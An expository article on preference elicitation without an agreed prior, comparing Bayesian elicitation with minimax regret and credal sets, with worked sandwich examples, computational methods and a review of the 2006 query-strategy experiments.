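# Eliciting preferences without an agreed prior, by minimax regret and sets of priors

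## Why a single prior over someone's values may be disputed

Preference elicitation means asking a person questions to learn enough about their values to choose well for them. Programs that recommend products, plan journeys or help a patient decide on a medical test depend on it. The aim is to learn about the person's utility function, a rule that gives each option a number for how good it is by their values.

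Asking people for their whole utility function rarely works. Campigotto, Battiti and Passerini (2015), in *Learning Modulo Theories for preference elicitation in hybrid domains*, point out that people often cannot say what they want until they see the options. Spelling everything out also takes more effort than most people will give, and it is usually unnecessary. Boutilier, Patrascu and colleagues (2006), in *Constraint-based Optimization and Utility Elicitation using the Minimax Decision Criterion*, observe that knowing very little of the utility function is often enough to find the best option, or one close to it.

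*Possibilistic Preference Elicitation by Minimax Regret* (Adam and Destercke, 2021) gives the example of someone who wants the best of four sandwiches, each scored from 0 to 10 for flavour and for cheapness. Their utility for a sandwich is w₁ times its flavour score plus (1 − w₁) times its cheapness score. The weight w₁ lies between 0 and 1, and only the person's answers can reveal it.

| Sandwich | Flavour | Cheapness | Utility | Best when w₁ is |
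|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese | 5 | 9 | 9 − 4w₁ | below 0.5 |
| Duck | 10 | 0 | 10w₁ | above 0.7 |
| Fish | 8 | 4 | 4 + 4w₁ | never |
| Ham | 7 | 7 | 7 | between 0.5 and 0.7 |

So nobody needs the exact weight. It is enough to know which of three ranges it falls in.

A query is a single question to the person. In a comparison query, the person says which of two options is better. If they answer "duck" to "cheese or duck?", that implies w₁ is above 9/14, about 0.64. A bound query establishes whether the utility of one option exceeds some number. Few people think about food in terms of utilities, so the question is usually posed as a choice involving a gamble. For example, the person might be asked whether they would rather have ham for certain, or a 60% chance of the best sandwich imaginable and a 40% chance of the worst. If the best has utility 1 and the worst has utility 0, a person who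 prefers the ham gives it a utility above 0.6.

### The Bayesian method

The usual method treats the unknown weight as a random quantity. It starts from a prior, a probability distribution over the possible utility functions before any answers come in. *Gradient-based Optimization for Bayesian Preference Elicitation* (Vendrov, Lu and colleagues, 2019) describes the rest of the method.

A response model gives the probability that a person with utility function u would give a particular answer. In the simplest model, people always name the option they value more. In the logistic model, they sometimes name the other option, and do so more often when the two are close in value. Bayes' rule then turns the prior into a posterior, in which the probability of u is proportional to its prior probability times the probability of the answer under u. The recommended option is the one with the highest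 expected utility, which is its utility averaged over the current distribution. When utility is a weighted sum, an option's expected utility depends on that distribution only through the average of w₁.

To choose a query, the program computes the expected value of information for each candidate. For every possible answer, it calculates the expected utility of the option it would then recommend. It averages these utilities, weighted by the probability of each answer, and subtracts the expected utility of its present recommendation. It then asks the query with the largest difference. This rule is myopic, meaning that it accounts for only one question ahead. Planning whole sequences of questions is much harder.

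Suppose the prior spreads w₁ evenly from 0 to 1 and the person makes no mistakes. The average weight is 0.5, so cheese and ham tie with an expected utility of 7. If we ask "cheese or duck?", the person answers "duck" with probability 5/14, which raises the average weight to 0.82 and gives duck an expected utility of 8.21. They answer "cheese" with probability 9/14, which lowers the average to 0.32 and gives cheese an expected utility of 7.71. The average of these two utilities, weighted by their probabilities, is 7.89, so the query is worth 0.89. No other pair of sandwiches gives a query worth as much. Learning w₁ exactly would be worth only 0.95, so further queries could add at most about 0.06 on average.

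The same quantities can be used to decide when to stop asking questions. *A POMDP Formulation of Preference Elicitation Problems* treats elicitation as planning under uncertainty, in which a question need not be asked if the time and patience it takes outweigh the value of the information it provides.

In *Making Rational Decisions using Adaptive Utility Elicitation*, Chajewska, Koller and Parr (2000) applied the full elicitation loop to a harder choice, whether to test for Down's syndrome during pregnancy. The tests carry a risk of miscarriage, and women differ in how they weigh that against having a child with Down's syndrome. Doctors had often used one utility function for everyone, which led them to advise every woman over 35 to have a test. Chajewska and colleagues had 51 utility functions from pregnant women who were considering the tests. They estimated a prior from four fifths of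 these and tested the method on the remaining fifth, repeating this for each fifth. Although the model had 108 outcomes, the program needed an average of only 2.3 to 3.9 questions, depending on the mother's age, to bring the expected loss below the looser of two thresholds. The actual loss averaged 0.01 to 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the worst was 0.28. Under the tighter threshold, the average rose to between 5.9 and 9.0 questions and the worst loss fell to 0.087.

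That setting is about as favourable as a prior can have, because the women who supplied the prior faced the same decision as the women it was used for.

### What the prior decides

Three invented priors for the sandwich example show how much depends on this first step. The first is the even spread above. The second comes from an adviser who thinks customers care mostly about flavour, and so spreads w₁ evenly between 0.5 and 1. The third comes from an adviser who thinks they care mostly about price, and so spreads w₁ evenly between 0 and 0.5.

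| Prior on w₁ | Recommendation before any answer | Best first question | Value of that question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even, 0 to 1 | Cheese or ham (tied at 7) | Cheese or duck? | 0.89 |
| Flavour, 0.5 to 1 | Duck (7.5) | Ham or duck? | 0.40 |
| Price, 0 to 0.5 | Cheese (8) | None worth asking | 0 |

A customer with w₁ = 0.9 values duck at 9 and cheese at 5.4. Under the flavour prior, they correctly get duck immediately. Under the even prior, they get duck after one question. Under the price prior, they get cheese without being asked anything, because cheese is best at every weight that prior allows.

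The hard edge at 0.5 rules this customer out from the start, but a prior without such an edge can fail in the same way. Suppose the probability density is highest at w₁ = 0 and falls linearly to zero at w₁ = 1. This prior leaves a 9% chance that duck is best, and its best query, "cheese or duck?", is worth 0.21 points. If the effort of answering is equivalent to losing 0.25 points, the program still asks nothing. Bayesians often say, rightly, that enough evidence outweighs a poor prior, but in elicitation the prior also affects how much evidence the program collects.

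Before the first answer, the prior is all there is to go on, as Arcanjo, Li and Stein point out in *Agentic-Priors* (2026). The prior can continue to affect results for some time after that. *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) reports experiments on learning a reward function, the score that an artificial agent tries to maximise. A prior built on a prediction of which features the original reward function had left underspecified beat a standard prior by 13.0% after five queries and by 11.3% after ten. When the prediction wrongly flagged a feature, the learner started out performing worse than a learner whose prior had the right features.

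### Where the disagreement comes from

The most ordinary obstacle to agreeing on a prior is a lack of data. Vendrov and colleagues note that a prior typically comes from past interactions with other users. Arcanjo and colleagues require that the earlier users' preferences come from the same population as the new user's, and that those users made a comparable choice among options with compatible attributes. A new product or service has no records of such choices.

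Language models may now partly make up for missing data. Arcanjo and colleagues asked one to estimate quantities with familiar units, such as how many francs a Swiss traveller would pay to save an hour, and converted the answers into the centre of a prior. On seven datasets, this prior predicted people's choices 5 to 40 percentage points better than an uninformed one before any choices were observed. By one measure of predictive accuracy, it was as useful as a survey of roughly 6 to 40 people. This answers the complaint about missing data, at least for a service's first users, but does less to settle how uncertain the prior should be. When the researchers also asked the model for plausible ranges, these had to be widened about sixteenfold, and the researchers ended up choosing a fixed spread themselves. The datasets also covered train journeys, cars, beer and credit cards, where people's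 trade-offs are already familiar.

Disagreement between people is a different kind of obstacle, and more data may not remove it. Suppose the flavour adviser and the price adviser both have a say. The obvious compromise is to average their priors, and an equal average gives the even spread from 0 to 1. If the flavour adviser's share of the average is between a half and nine tenths, the averaged prior leads to a recommendation of ham, which neither adviser would have chosen. Ham may be a decent compromise, but the recommendation depends on the shares, so the advisers would have to agree on those too.

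Some decisions combine both obstacles, such as how to allocate donor hearts in the United States, where more than 100,000 people are waiting for a solid-organ transplant. An allocation policy has to balance survival after the operation against deaths on the waiting list, geography and equity. Earlier studies mostly asked stakeholders which of two patients should come first. In *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation*, Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues (2026) argue that this confuses means with ends. They instead asked each participant roughly 40 questions about the long-run results of whole policies. Answers about pairs of patients would be a doubtful basis for a prior over preferences between policies, and the participants have no obvious reason to accept one another's guesses about what people value.

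Choosing which values an AI system should serve is harder still in both respects. No database records the considered preferences of people who have made that choice before and lived with the result. The parties may also disagree about what typical human values are, which is what a prior over values describes.

### Must there be one prior anyway?

Boutilier and colleagues give two practical reasons for doing without a prior. Reasonable priors over the utility functions of a wide class of users are often very hard to develop, and utility functions are so complex that representing and updating a distribution over them requires approximation. They argue that bounds on a person's utilities are generally easier to obtain and compute with.

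The second reason is somewhat weaker now than it was in 2006. Vendrov and colleagues, for instance, recast the search for a good query as a smooth optimisation problem, which ordinary machine-learning software can solve for large catalogues. Building the prior is still difficult.

Boutilier and colleagues also object that a recommendation that is nearly optimal on average is "cold comfort" to the person for whom it turns out badly. They cite reports that clients in automated procurement wanted a guaranteed limit on how much money they might be forgoing. The prenatal study shows how far the average and worst cases can differ, with an average loss of a few hundredths and a worst loss of 0.28.

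They also record the Bayesian reply that an uncertain decision maker might as well write down a subjective assessment of the possibilities, and that a rule that looks only at the worst case is too cautious. *Preference Construction* (2025), a Bayesian framework, allows for such an assessment because its prior can include the participant's own judgments about the problem.

The reply has some force, because anyone who recommends ham acts as if the average of w₁ lay between 0.5 and 0.7, even if they never wrote down a prior. Stating that assumption lets others criticise it.

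Stating your own prior works best when you are deciding for yourself. Boutilier and colleagues are concerned with a system's uncertainty about somebody else's utility function, which raises the question of whose prior to use. A group that disagrees about this can choose a prior only by settling the dispute or letting one member decide. It is also not clear that a rational person needs a single distribution. Pericchi (1998), in *Sets of Prior Probabilities and Bayesian Robustness*, cites a proof by the statistician Peter Walley that behaviour can be coherent without arbitrarily fine distinctions between probabilities. Pericchi adds that the prior is, or at least seems to be, the weakest link in Bayesian reasoning.

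### Two ways to keep a set

One alternative drops probabilities and keeps a set of utility functions, an approach called strict uncertainty. For the sandwiches, the set begins as every w₁ from 0 to 1. The answer "duck" to "cheese or duck?" removes every weight below 0.64 but doesn't make any remaining weight likelier than another. The program then judges each option by the most utility the person could lose by taking it, under any utility function still in the set. Both advisers can accept the initial set because it contains every weight that either thinks possible. The first phase of Zilberstein and colleagues' procedure eliminates attribute weights this way. *Coordinate-wise Polyhedral Method for Eliciting Multivariate Linear Utility and Univariate Nonlinear Utility* (2026) designs each comparison from the current set and assumes that the person never answers wrongly.

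The other alternative is to keep probabilities but use more than one prior. A credal set is a set of priors, used when nobody can show, or get the others to agree, that one of them is right. The set could include both the flavour prior and the price prior. Each would be updated on every answer, and if they favoured different sandwiches, a further rule would have to settle the choice. Pericchi distinguishes two interpretations of a credal set. Either each member is a prior that somebody could sensibly hold, or only the range of probabilities spanned by the whole set matters. A credal set can express partial agreement that a bare set of utility functions cannot, such as that w₁ is more likely than not to exceed a half. The parties still have to agree to rule out some distributions. Pericchi notes that if the set includes every possible distribution, the probabilities after the evidence usually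 still range from 0 to 1.

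## Minimax regret over a set of utility functions

A program that keeps a set of utility functions instead of a prior can judge each option by the most utility the person could lose by choosing it. The minimax regret rule recommends the option with the smallest maximum loss. Boutilier and colleagues use "regret" to mean this loss of utility, not a feeling.

### How the rule works

Let U be the feasible set, which contains every utility function still consistent with what the program knows. The definition has three stages. The pairwise max regret of choosing x instead of y is the most by which y could turn out better:

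PMR(x, y, U) = max over u in U of [u(y) − u(x)]

The max regret of x is its pairwise max regret against its worst rival:

MR(x, U) = max over available y of PMR(x, y, U)

The minimax regret of U is the smallest max regret that any available option achieves:

MMR(U) = min over available x of MR(x, U)

The program recommends the x that achieves this minimum. You can imagine an adversary who sees your choice of x, then picks the person's utility function and a rival option to make the loss from choosing x over the rival as large as possible. The rival will always be the best option under that utility function, since any other would give a smaller loss.

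Adam and Destercke calculate these quantities for the four sandwiches before the person has answered any questions, when w₁ could be anywhere from 0 to 1. Each number below is the most a person could lose by choosing the sandwich on the left instead of the one at the top.

| Choice | Cheese | Duck | Fish | Ham | Max regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese | 0 | 5 | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| Duck | 9 | 0 | 4 | 7 | 9 |
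| Fish | 5 | 2 | 0 | 3 | 5 |
| Ham | 2 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 3 |

For example, a person who cares only about cheapness values cheese at 9 and duck at 0, so choosing duck could leave them 9 points worse off than choosing cheese. The program recommends ham because it has the smallest maximum regret. Ham's regret is largest for a person who cares only about flavour, who values duck 3 points more than ham.

To fill in this table, we only need to check w₁ = 0 and w₁ = 1. When utility is a weighted sum, the difference in utility between two options is linear in w₁, so it is highest at one end of the range from 0 to 1. Duck's advantage over cheese, for instance, is 14w₁ − 9.

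With more criteria, the feasible weights form a polytope, a flat-sided shape such as a triangle or a pyramid. A linear function always reaches its maximum over a polytope at a corner. Each answer to a comparison query cuts off part of the polytope and can create new corners. If the person answers "duck" to "cheese or duck?", the corners become w₁ = 9/14 and w₁ = 1. Duck is now the recommendation, and its max regret is only 0.57, the amount by which ham beats it at w₁ = 9/14. A polytope can have too many corners to list, but linear programming, a standard method for maximising a linear function under linear constraints, finds the maximum without listing them. Each ordered pair of options needs one such calculation, so the four sandwiches need twelve.

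The drawback is that a few extreme cases determine the result. Ham's max regret of 3 comes entirely from the case w₁ = 1, and it would fall to 2 if everyone agreed that no customer has a weight above 0.9. In *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty*, Anderson and Zachary (2022) discuss this problem in infrastructure planning, where the uncertainty is about future scenarios, and argue that planners who use minimax rules often replace arbitrary probabilities with an equally arbitrary choice of a few scenarios.

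### Comparison with maximin and an even prior

Maximin utility, which also works without a prior, picks the option whose lowest utility over U is highest. The lowest utilities are 5 for cheese, 0 for duck, 4 for fish and 7 for ham, so maximin also picks ham. Cheese and ham tied on expected utility under the even prior, but minimax regret favors ham because its maximum regret is 3, compared with 5 for cheese.

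Maximin and minimax regret can disagree even when U contains just two utility functions, u₁ and u₂. Option X is worth 6 under u₁ and 5 under u₂, while option Y is worth 4 and 8. Maximin picks X, because its lowest utility is 5 and Y's is 4. Minimax regret picks Y, because Y falls at most 2 points short of the better option, while X can fall 3 points short. Giving u₁ and u₂ equal probability also favours Y, whose expected utility is 6, compared with 5.5 for X.

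When the uncertainty is about a person's values, maximin has a weakness, which is that its choice can change even when the preferences under each utility function stay the same. Adding 3 to the utility of every option under u₁ doesn't change the preferences it describes. But X is now worth 9 and 5, Y is worth 7 and 8, and the maximin choice switches from X to Y. The regrets stay the same, because the extra 3 cancels out when we subtract one utility from another. Multiplying u₁ by a positive constant also preserves the preferences but changes the regrets, so the scale of each utility function still matters.

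Planners have a similar reason to prefer minimax regret. Anderson and Zachary describe a disaster scenario in which every option is expensive. A planner who minimises the worst-case cost will choose whichever option is slightly cheaper in that scenario, even if it is much more expensive in every other.

They also compared the two rules on random problems with three options and two equally likely scenarios, drawing each cost uniformly from 0 to 1. Minimising the worst-case cost gave an average cost of 0.343, and minimax regret gave 0.329. A planner who knew the scenarios were equally likely and minimised expected cost would average 0.325. Minimax regret therefore did almost as well without using the probabilities, although a problem this small and symmetrical is an easy test.

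### From states of the world to utility functions

The statistician Leonard Savage proposed minimax regret in 1951 for a different problem, in which decision makers know what they want but don't know which state of the world they are in. Boutilier and colleagues note that Savage could not give a "categorical" defence of the rule. Economists later used anticipated regret to explain why real people violate expected utility theory. Planners adopted the rule, sometimes under the name "least worst regret". Anderson and Zachary list proposals to use it for flood defences, waste management and the siting of facilities.

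In 2001, Boutilier, Bacchus and Brafman applied minimax regret to uncertainty about a user's utility function, in work on graphical models of utility. Wang and Boutilier used it in 2003 to guide which questions to ask. *Constraint-based Optimization with the Minimax Decision Criterion*, by Boutilier, Patrascu and colleagues, showed the same year how to compute minimax regret for products with billions of possible configurations.

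The formulas are the same as Savage's, with utility functions in place of states of the world. In practice, though, you usually can't find out the future state of the world in advance, but you can ask a person what they want, so a high minimax regret is a reason to ask another question.

### Computing it for billions of options

The 2006 study by Boutilier and colleagues includes a car-rental problem with 26 attributes, such as the car's size, manufacturer and luggage space. These give 61,917,360,000 possible configurations. It is impractical to store a separate utility for each one, let alone compare every pair.

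To make the problem manageable, Boutilier and colleagues assume that utility is generalized additive, which means that it is a sum of small terms, each depending on only a few attributes:

u(x) = f₁(x[1]) + f₂(x[2]) + … + f_K(x[K])

Here x[k] means the attributes of x that matter to term k. In a simple weighted sum, every term depends on a single attribute. The more general form also allows attributes that matter in combination, such as a swimming pool that is only useful if the house has a large yard and a fence. The car-rental problem has 36 terms with at most five attributes each, and 435 numbers are enough to specify the whole utility function.

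Suppose each of these numbers has a known lower and upper bound. The program can then calculate pairwise max regret one term at a time. If two cars have the same values for all the attributes in a term, that term contributes nothing, because the same unknown number is subtracted from itself. Otherwise, the term contributes its worst case, which is the rival's upper bound minus the chosen car's lower bound. If a term lies between 10 and 14 for the chosen car and between 8 and 15 for the rival, it contributes 15 − 10 = 5. The pairwise max regret is the sum of these contributions.

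Finding a car's worst rival is now an integer programme, an optimisation problem with yes-or-no variables that standard software can solve. Finding the car with the smallest max regret is harder, because its max regret has to be at least as large as its pairwise max regret against every feasible rival. That is one constraint per rival, and there may be billions of them. Constraint generation avoids writing most of them down:

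1. Start a list of rivals containing any one feasible option.
2. Find the option x* with the smallest max regret against the rivals on the list. Call this regret m.
3. Search all feasible options for the worst rival to x*. Call the regret against that rival r.
4. If r is larger than m, add the new rival to the list and return to step 2. If they are equal, x* is the minimax-regret option.

This works because the true minimax regret always lies between m and r. It is at least m because an adversary restricted to the list has fewer ways of causing regret, and at most r because the program could stop immediately and recommend x*.

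In the sandwich example, suppose the list starts with cheese. Cheese has no regret against itself, so step 2 selects cheese with m = 0. Its worst rival is duck, with r = 5, so the procedure adds duck to the list. Against cheese and duck together, the best choice is ham, with m = 3. Ham's worst rival is also duck, with r = 3, so the procedure stops without adding fish or ham to the list.

In the car-rental problem, the procedure generated only 63 constraints and took 15 seconds. A house-buying problem with about 48 million configurations needed 7 constraints and took 0.48 seconds. These figures depend a lot on the details. The 2003 paper reported 7 constraints and 40 seconds for a car-rental problem with the same number of configurations, and in both cases the researchers set the initial bounds by hand. On randomly generated problems, the running time grew exponentially with the number of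 attributes, but with 30 attributes the procedure needed an average of only 47 of the 2.8 × 10¹⁶ possible constraints.

The program has to recompute minimax regret after every answer, so the calculation needs to be fast. Tighter bounds make it much faster, and rivals found before one question are usually still useful after it. The program can also stop early and use the current values of m and r as bounds. In one car-rental run, the procedure took 24.6 seconds but generated the first ten constraints in 1.7 seconds, and m rose fastest near the start.

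Comparison queries make the calculation harder. A preference for one car over another constrains the total of several terms, so the program can no longer treat the bounds on each term separately. Boutilier and colleagues handle this with a larger integer program.

Braziunas and Boutilier (2012), in *Minimax regret based elicitation of generalized additive utilities*, point out that when two terms share an attribute, we can move utility from one to the other without changing the total. A question about one term alone may therefore have no definite answer. They instead ask about the attributes in one term while holding every other attribute that shares a term with them at a fixed reference level. These questions are more complicated, but finding the recommended option still took about a second in their tests, which included a car-rental problem of similar size and a database of 186 apartments.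 The apartment database needed no integer programming because the program could compare the listings directly.

### How an unchosen option can change the recommendation

The oldest objection to minimax regret is that the choice between two options can depend on which other options are available. Suppose we add to the earlier example a third option, Z, worth 10 under u₁ and 0 under u₂.

| Option | Utility under u₁ | Utility under u₂ | Max regret without Z | Max regret with Z |
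|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 6 | 5 | 3 | 4 |
| Y | 4 | 8 | 2 | 6 |
| Z | 10 | 0 | – | 8 |

Without Z, the rule picks Y. With Z available, someone with utility function u₁ could get 10 points, so they would fall 6 points short with Y but only 4 with X. Adding Z therefore changes the recommendation from Y to X, even though the rule doesn't pick Z.

Minimax regret violates the independence of irrelevant alternatives, the principle that adding an option should not change the choice unless the new option is chosen. Maximin and expected utility both satisfy this principle, because each option's score under them does not depend on the other options. *Choice Structures in Games* (2023) explains that no single preference ranking can represent the choices of someone who minimises regret.

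Anderson and Zachary add that pairwise choices can form a cycle. For example, suppose three options have values (5, 5, 5), (2, 7, 6) and (3, 4, 8) under three utility functions. When the options are offered two at a time, minimax regret picks the first over the second, the second over the third, and the third over the first.

They also warn that the rule is open to manipulation. A firm submitting projects for a planner to choose between could include one that has no chance of winning but improves the prospects of another. Similarly, the seller of X could add Z to an online catalogue. The recommendation can also change for innocent reasons, for example because Z sells out.

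However, a new option can help the seller of X manipulate the rule only if it is strictly the best under some utility function in U. Otherwise, it leaves the other options' max regrets unchanged. Fish is never the best sandwich, so taking it off the menu would leave the max regrets of cheese, duck and ham at 5, 9 and 3. *Maximin Safety* (2015) concludes that minimax regret can't produce the decoy effect, in which adding a clearly inferior version of a product makes people more likely to buy the original.

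A recent result in *Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions* (Lim and Park, 2026) strengthens the objection. The paper describes minimax regret as a game against nature. If the game has an equilibrium, the minimax-regret choice is also optimal for a Bayesian with a particular prior, the least favourable prior. But this prior depends on the available options. If the program may choose at random between options, the least favourable prior in our example gives u₁ a probability of 0.6 without Z and 0.57 with it. A real belief about someone's values should not change because a new option became available.

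If the program has to name a single option, recommending X is even harder to defend. X has a higher expected utility than Y only if the probability of u₁ is above 0.6, and a higher expected utility than Z only if that probability is below 0.56, so no prior makes X the best choice. A lottery with a 65% chance of Y and a 35% chance of Z has an expected utility of 6.1 under u₁ and 5.2 under u₂, which beats X in both cases.

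### What the axioms say

Every simple rule for choosing without agreed probabilities seems to have a flaw of this kind. The mathematician John Milnor compared several of these rules in *Games Against Nature* (1951), a RAND Corporation memorandum later printed in 1954. He listed properties, called axioms, that a good rule should have and worked out which rules have them. TU Delft's *Lecture Slides Chapter 10* (2010) presents the axioms in plain language.

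The axiom of bonus invariance requires that the choice stay the same if every option gains the same amount in one state. Maximin violates it, as we saw when adding 3 to every utility under u₁ changed its choice from X to Y. The axiom of column duplication requires that listing the same state twice make no difference. The rule that treats all listed states as equally likely violates it. If we list u₁ twice, its probability rises from a half to two thirds, and X overtakes Y in expected utility, 5.67 to 5.33. Minimax regret satisfies both axioms but violates row adjunction, which requires that adding a new option not change the ranking of the old ones.

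Hayashi (2008) and Stoye (2011) later studied which axioms lead to minimax regret when choices can depend on the menu. Hayashi's *Regret aversion and opportunity dependence* models a decision maker who anticipates regret but may still consider some states likelier than others. Minimax regret with a set of priors, which generalises Savage's rule, is a special case of this model. Stoye's *Axioms for minimax regret choice correspondences* uses choice correspondences, which specify the acceptable options from each possible menu and so don't require one fixed ranking.

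According to Anderson and Zachary, Stoye gives eight axioms that together imply minimax regret. Two of them are weaker versions of the independence of irrelevant alternatives. One applies only when nothing is uncertain, meaning each option has the same outcome in every state. The other applies when, in every state, some existing option is at least as good as the new one. Neither rules out the effect of Z, which is better than both X and Y under u₁. Stoye even uses violations of independence to identify ambiguity, inferring that a person lacks definite probabilities when their choices depend on irrelevant alternatives.

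Most of the axioms in *Weighted Sets of Probabilities and Minimax Weighted Expected Regret* (2013) characterise expected utility with a single prior if they are required to hold regardless of the menu. Anyone who wants to keep those axioms and still avoid a prior therefore has to let preferences depend on the menu. This shows that minimax regret is a coherent position, but someone who finds the switch from Y to X absurd can reasonably reject one of Stoye's axioms.

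Defenders of the rule reply that the menu determines what a person can lose. A person with utility function u₁ who is given Y misses out on 2 points if Z is not for sale and 6 if it is. Procurement clients who worry about missing a better deal care about this difference. This is a good reason to report max regret, but a weaker reason to use it to choose between X and Y, because adding Z doesn't change how those two compare under either utility function.

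The objection is also weaker in elicitation than in Savage's original problem, because further questions can remove the uncertainty that causes it. If the person's answers rule out u₁, Y is the best option whether or not Z is available. An option with a max regret of zero is at least as good as every available rival under every utility function left in U, so adding a product cannot make one of those rivals a better choice. A new product can change which existing option minimax regret favours only if the program has to make a recommendation while the minimax regret is still above zero.

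## Choosing questions that reduce the worst case

If the minimax regret is too high, the program can ask the person a question. Each answer rules out some utility functions, which leaves the adversary fewer ways to cause regret. The minimax regret therefore either falls or stays the same.

Boutilier and colleagues turn this into a loop:

1. Compute the minimax regret of the feasible set U.
2. If it is below a threshold τ, stop and recommend the minimax-regret option.
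3. Otherwise, ask a query.
4. Remove from U every utility function that contradicts the answer, then return to step 1.

The threshold τ is in units of utility, so if utility is measured in money, τ is the amount the client is prepared to risk forgoing. The program can also continue until the regret is zero, which proves that no available option is better, or stop once any further improvement would be worth less than the effort of answering more questions.

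### The loop on the four sandwiches

In Adam and Destercke's example, the program starts by recommending the ham sandwich, which has a max regret of 3. The duck sandwich causes this regret, so the obvious first question is "ham or duck?"

If the person answers "duck", then 10w₁ is at least 7, so w₁ is at least 0.7. Duck is the best sandwich at every such weight, so the minimax regret is zero and the loop ends after one question.

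If the person answers "ham", w₁ lies between 0 and 0.7. Ham's max regret falls from 3 to 2, and this regret is now relative to cheese. Cheese has a max regret of only 0.8, at w₁ = 0.7, where cheese is worth 6.2 and ham is worth 7. The program would therefore switch its recommendation to cheese, with a minimax regret of 0.8. This is consistent with the person's answer, because they chose ham only over duck.

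The next question is "cheese or ham?" The answer "cheese" means that w₁ is at most 0.5, and "ham" means that it is between 0.5 and 0.7. Either way, the chosen sandwich is the best one and the minimax regret is zero. With a threshold of 1, the program would have skipped this second question.

At w₁ = 0.7, duck is also worth 7, so ham and duck tie as the worst-case rival to cheese in the second round. If the program chose duck instead and asked "cheese or duck?", the answer "cheese" would leave a minimax regret of 0.57, and reaching zero would take a third question.

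### Asking about utilities with a gamble

Comparison queries work well for the sandwich example, but Boutilier and colleagues mainly studied bound queries, such as the earlier choice between ham for certain and a gamble on the best or worst sandwich. Decision analysts call this a standard gamble. Choosing the ham raises the lower bound on its utility, and choosing the gamble lowers the upper bound.

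Every question uses the same best and worst outcomes, which puts all the answers on one scale. If someone says "I don't know" because the two choices seem about equal, the program can record that the option's utility is close to the gamble's probability of the best outcome.

For a product with 26 attributes, the program asks about one term of the utility function at a time, such as the term for the combination of engine and transmission. Putting the terms on a common scale usually takes a few extra questions about whole products, unless each term already measures how much the person would pay for a combination of attributes.

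### Which question to ask

The utility function for a configurable product may have over a hundred unknown parameters, each with a lower and an upper bound. Boutilier and colleagues call the difference between the bounds the gap. They tested several strategies for choosing which parameter to ask about. In nearly all of them, the question is whether the chosen parameter lies above the midpoint between its bounds, so either answer halves the gap.

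The simplest strategy, **halve largest gap**, picks the parameter with the largest gap. Adding up the largest gap from each term of the utility function gives an upper bound on the minimax regret, so shrinking the gaps must eventually shrink the regret. This gives the strategy a worst-case limit on the number of questions.

However, this strategy chooses questions without considering which options are available. In the sandwich example, the only unknown is w₁, so the program would ask whether w₁ is above 0.5, then 0.25 or 0.75, and so on. A person with w₁ = 0.69 would need to answer seven questions before the regret reached zero, because the halving must separate 0.69 from 0.7, where duck overtakes ham. Asking "ham or duck?" and then "cheese or ham?" would reduce the regret to zero in two questions.

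The **current-solution strategy** focuses on two options, the one that minimizes max regret and the rival that causes its max regret. With comparison queries, the program asks the person to choose between them, as it did with ham and duck. With bound queries, it asks about the parameter with the largest gap among those that contribute to the utility of either option.

In the car example, one term lies between 10 and 14 for the recommended car and between 8 and 15 for its rival, so it contributes 15 − 10 = 5 to the regret. The rival's range is wider, so the program asks whether the rival's value exceeds 11.5. If it doesn't, the contribution falls to 11.5 − 10 = 1.5. If it does, the contribution stays at 5, because the adversary was already assuming a value of 15. Minimax regret may fall even then, because the answer can reduce the max regret of another car.

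Comparison queries have a similar asymmetry. If the person prefers the recommended option, its regret relative to that rival falls to zero. If they prefer the rival, the adversary's utility function is still possible, and the regret may not fall. Boutilier and colleagues expected that this answer would usually still rule out many utility functions, but they didn't test comparison queries. They showed that neither answer to a current-solution query can contradict the earlier ones, although a person can still answer wrongly.

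Both parts of the current solution come from a minimax calculation, which can be slow. The **optimistic-pessimistic strategy** replaces them with two options that are easier to find. The optimistic option has the highest upper bound on its utility, so it is a likely choice for the adversary. The pessimistic option has the highest lower bound, so it is a safe recommendation. The program asks about the parameter with the largest gap in either option. Among the sandwiches, duck could be worth as much as 10 and ham is always worth 7, so this strategy picks the same pair as the current solution.

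With the **myopically optimal strategy**, the program computes what the minimax regret would be after a "yes" and after a "no" for each parameter, averages the two, and asks the question with the lowest average. This takes two minimax calculations per parameter for every question asked, so it is only practical for small problems. The plain average also treats "yes" and "no" as equally likely, which is a probability assumption nobody has agreed to. A program with several priors would get a different average from each.

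Boutilier and colleagues tried two more strategies. The first is to find the available option with the widest range of possible utilities and ask about its largest gap. The second is to try to bring the upper bound of the optimistic option below that of the runner-up, or else to show that the optimistic option is the best.

### The 2006 experiments

To compare the strategies, Boutilier and colleagues simulated 45 users for each problem. They gave each user a random utility function within the initial bounds and assumed that the user answered every question correctly. They drew the parameters uniformly between the bounds in one set of runs and made values near the middle more likely in another. The program never used these distributions to choose its questions, and the results were similar for both.

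The first experiments used small random problems with ten attributes so that they could include the myopically optimal strategy. The current-solution and optimistic-pessimistic strategies reduced regret almost as fast, with far less computation.

The larger tests used the car-rental and house-buying problems from the previous section. Boutilier, Patrascu and colleagues give the model sizes in *Regret-based Utility Elicitation in Constraint-based Decision Problems*, the 2005 conference version of this work. The car-rental model here has 150 parameters, whereas the one in the timing tests had 435. The table shows average minimax regret under the current-solution strategy as a percentage of the best option's utility.

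| | Car rental | House buying |
|---|---|---|
| Utility parameters | 150 | 100 |
| Regret before any questions | 18% | 40% |
| Regret after 80 questions | Under 2% | Not stated |
| Regret after about 120 questions | Not stated | Under 5% |
| Regret after 160 questions | Almost zero | Not stated |
| Seconds per question, current solution | 83 | 14 |
| Seconds per question, optimistic-pessimistic | 0.1 | 0.1 |

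Eighty-three seconds is too long to wait for each question about a rental car, but stopping the minimax calculation after five seconds made almost no difference to the quality of the questions. The optimistic-pessimistic strategy also did very well, and on the house-buying problem its results were almost identical to those of the current-solution strategy. Its time of 0.1 seconds excludes the occasional minimax calculation needed to decide when to stop.

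Halving the largest gap did much worse, even though it has the strongest theoretical guarantee. Boutilier and colleagues explain that it ignores which products are available. If no company rents out a two-seater with room for six suitcases, there is no point in learning how much the customer would like one. For this reason, asking about the available option with the widest range of utilities did significantly better than halving the largest gap in the car-rental problem. The strategy based on the runner-up almost stalled because its questions lowered the upper bound of the optimistic option too slowly.

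These experiments are good evidence about which strategies work best, because every strategy was tested on the same problems and results varied little between runs. They are weaker evidence of how many questions a real person would need to answer. Boutilier and colleagues deliberately chose very large problems to test the limits of the computation. They admit that 160 questions may be too many for an ordinary purchase, but consider that number reasonable when the stakes are high.

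The percentages are also upper bounds on the loss, so the program may have found the best car for a simulated customer long before it could prove that no other car was better.

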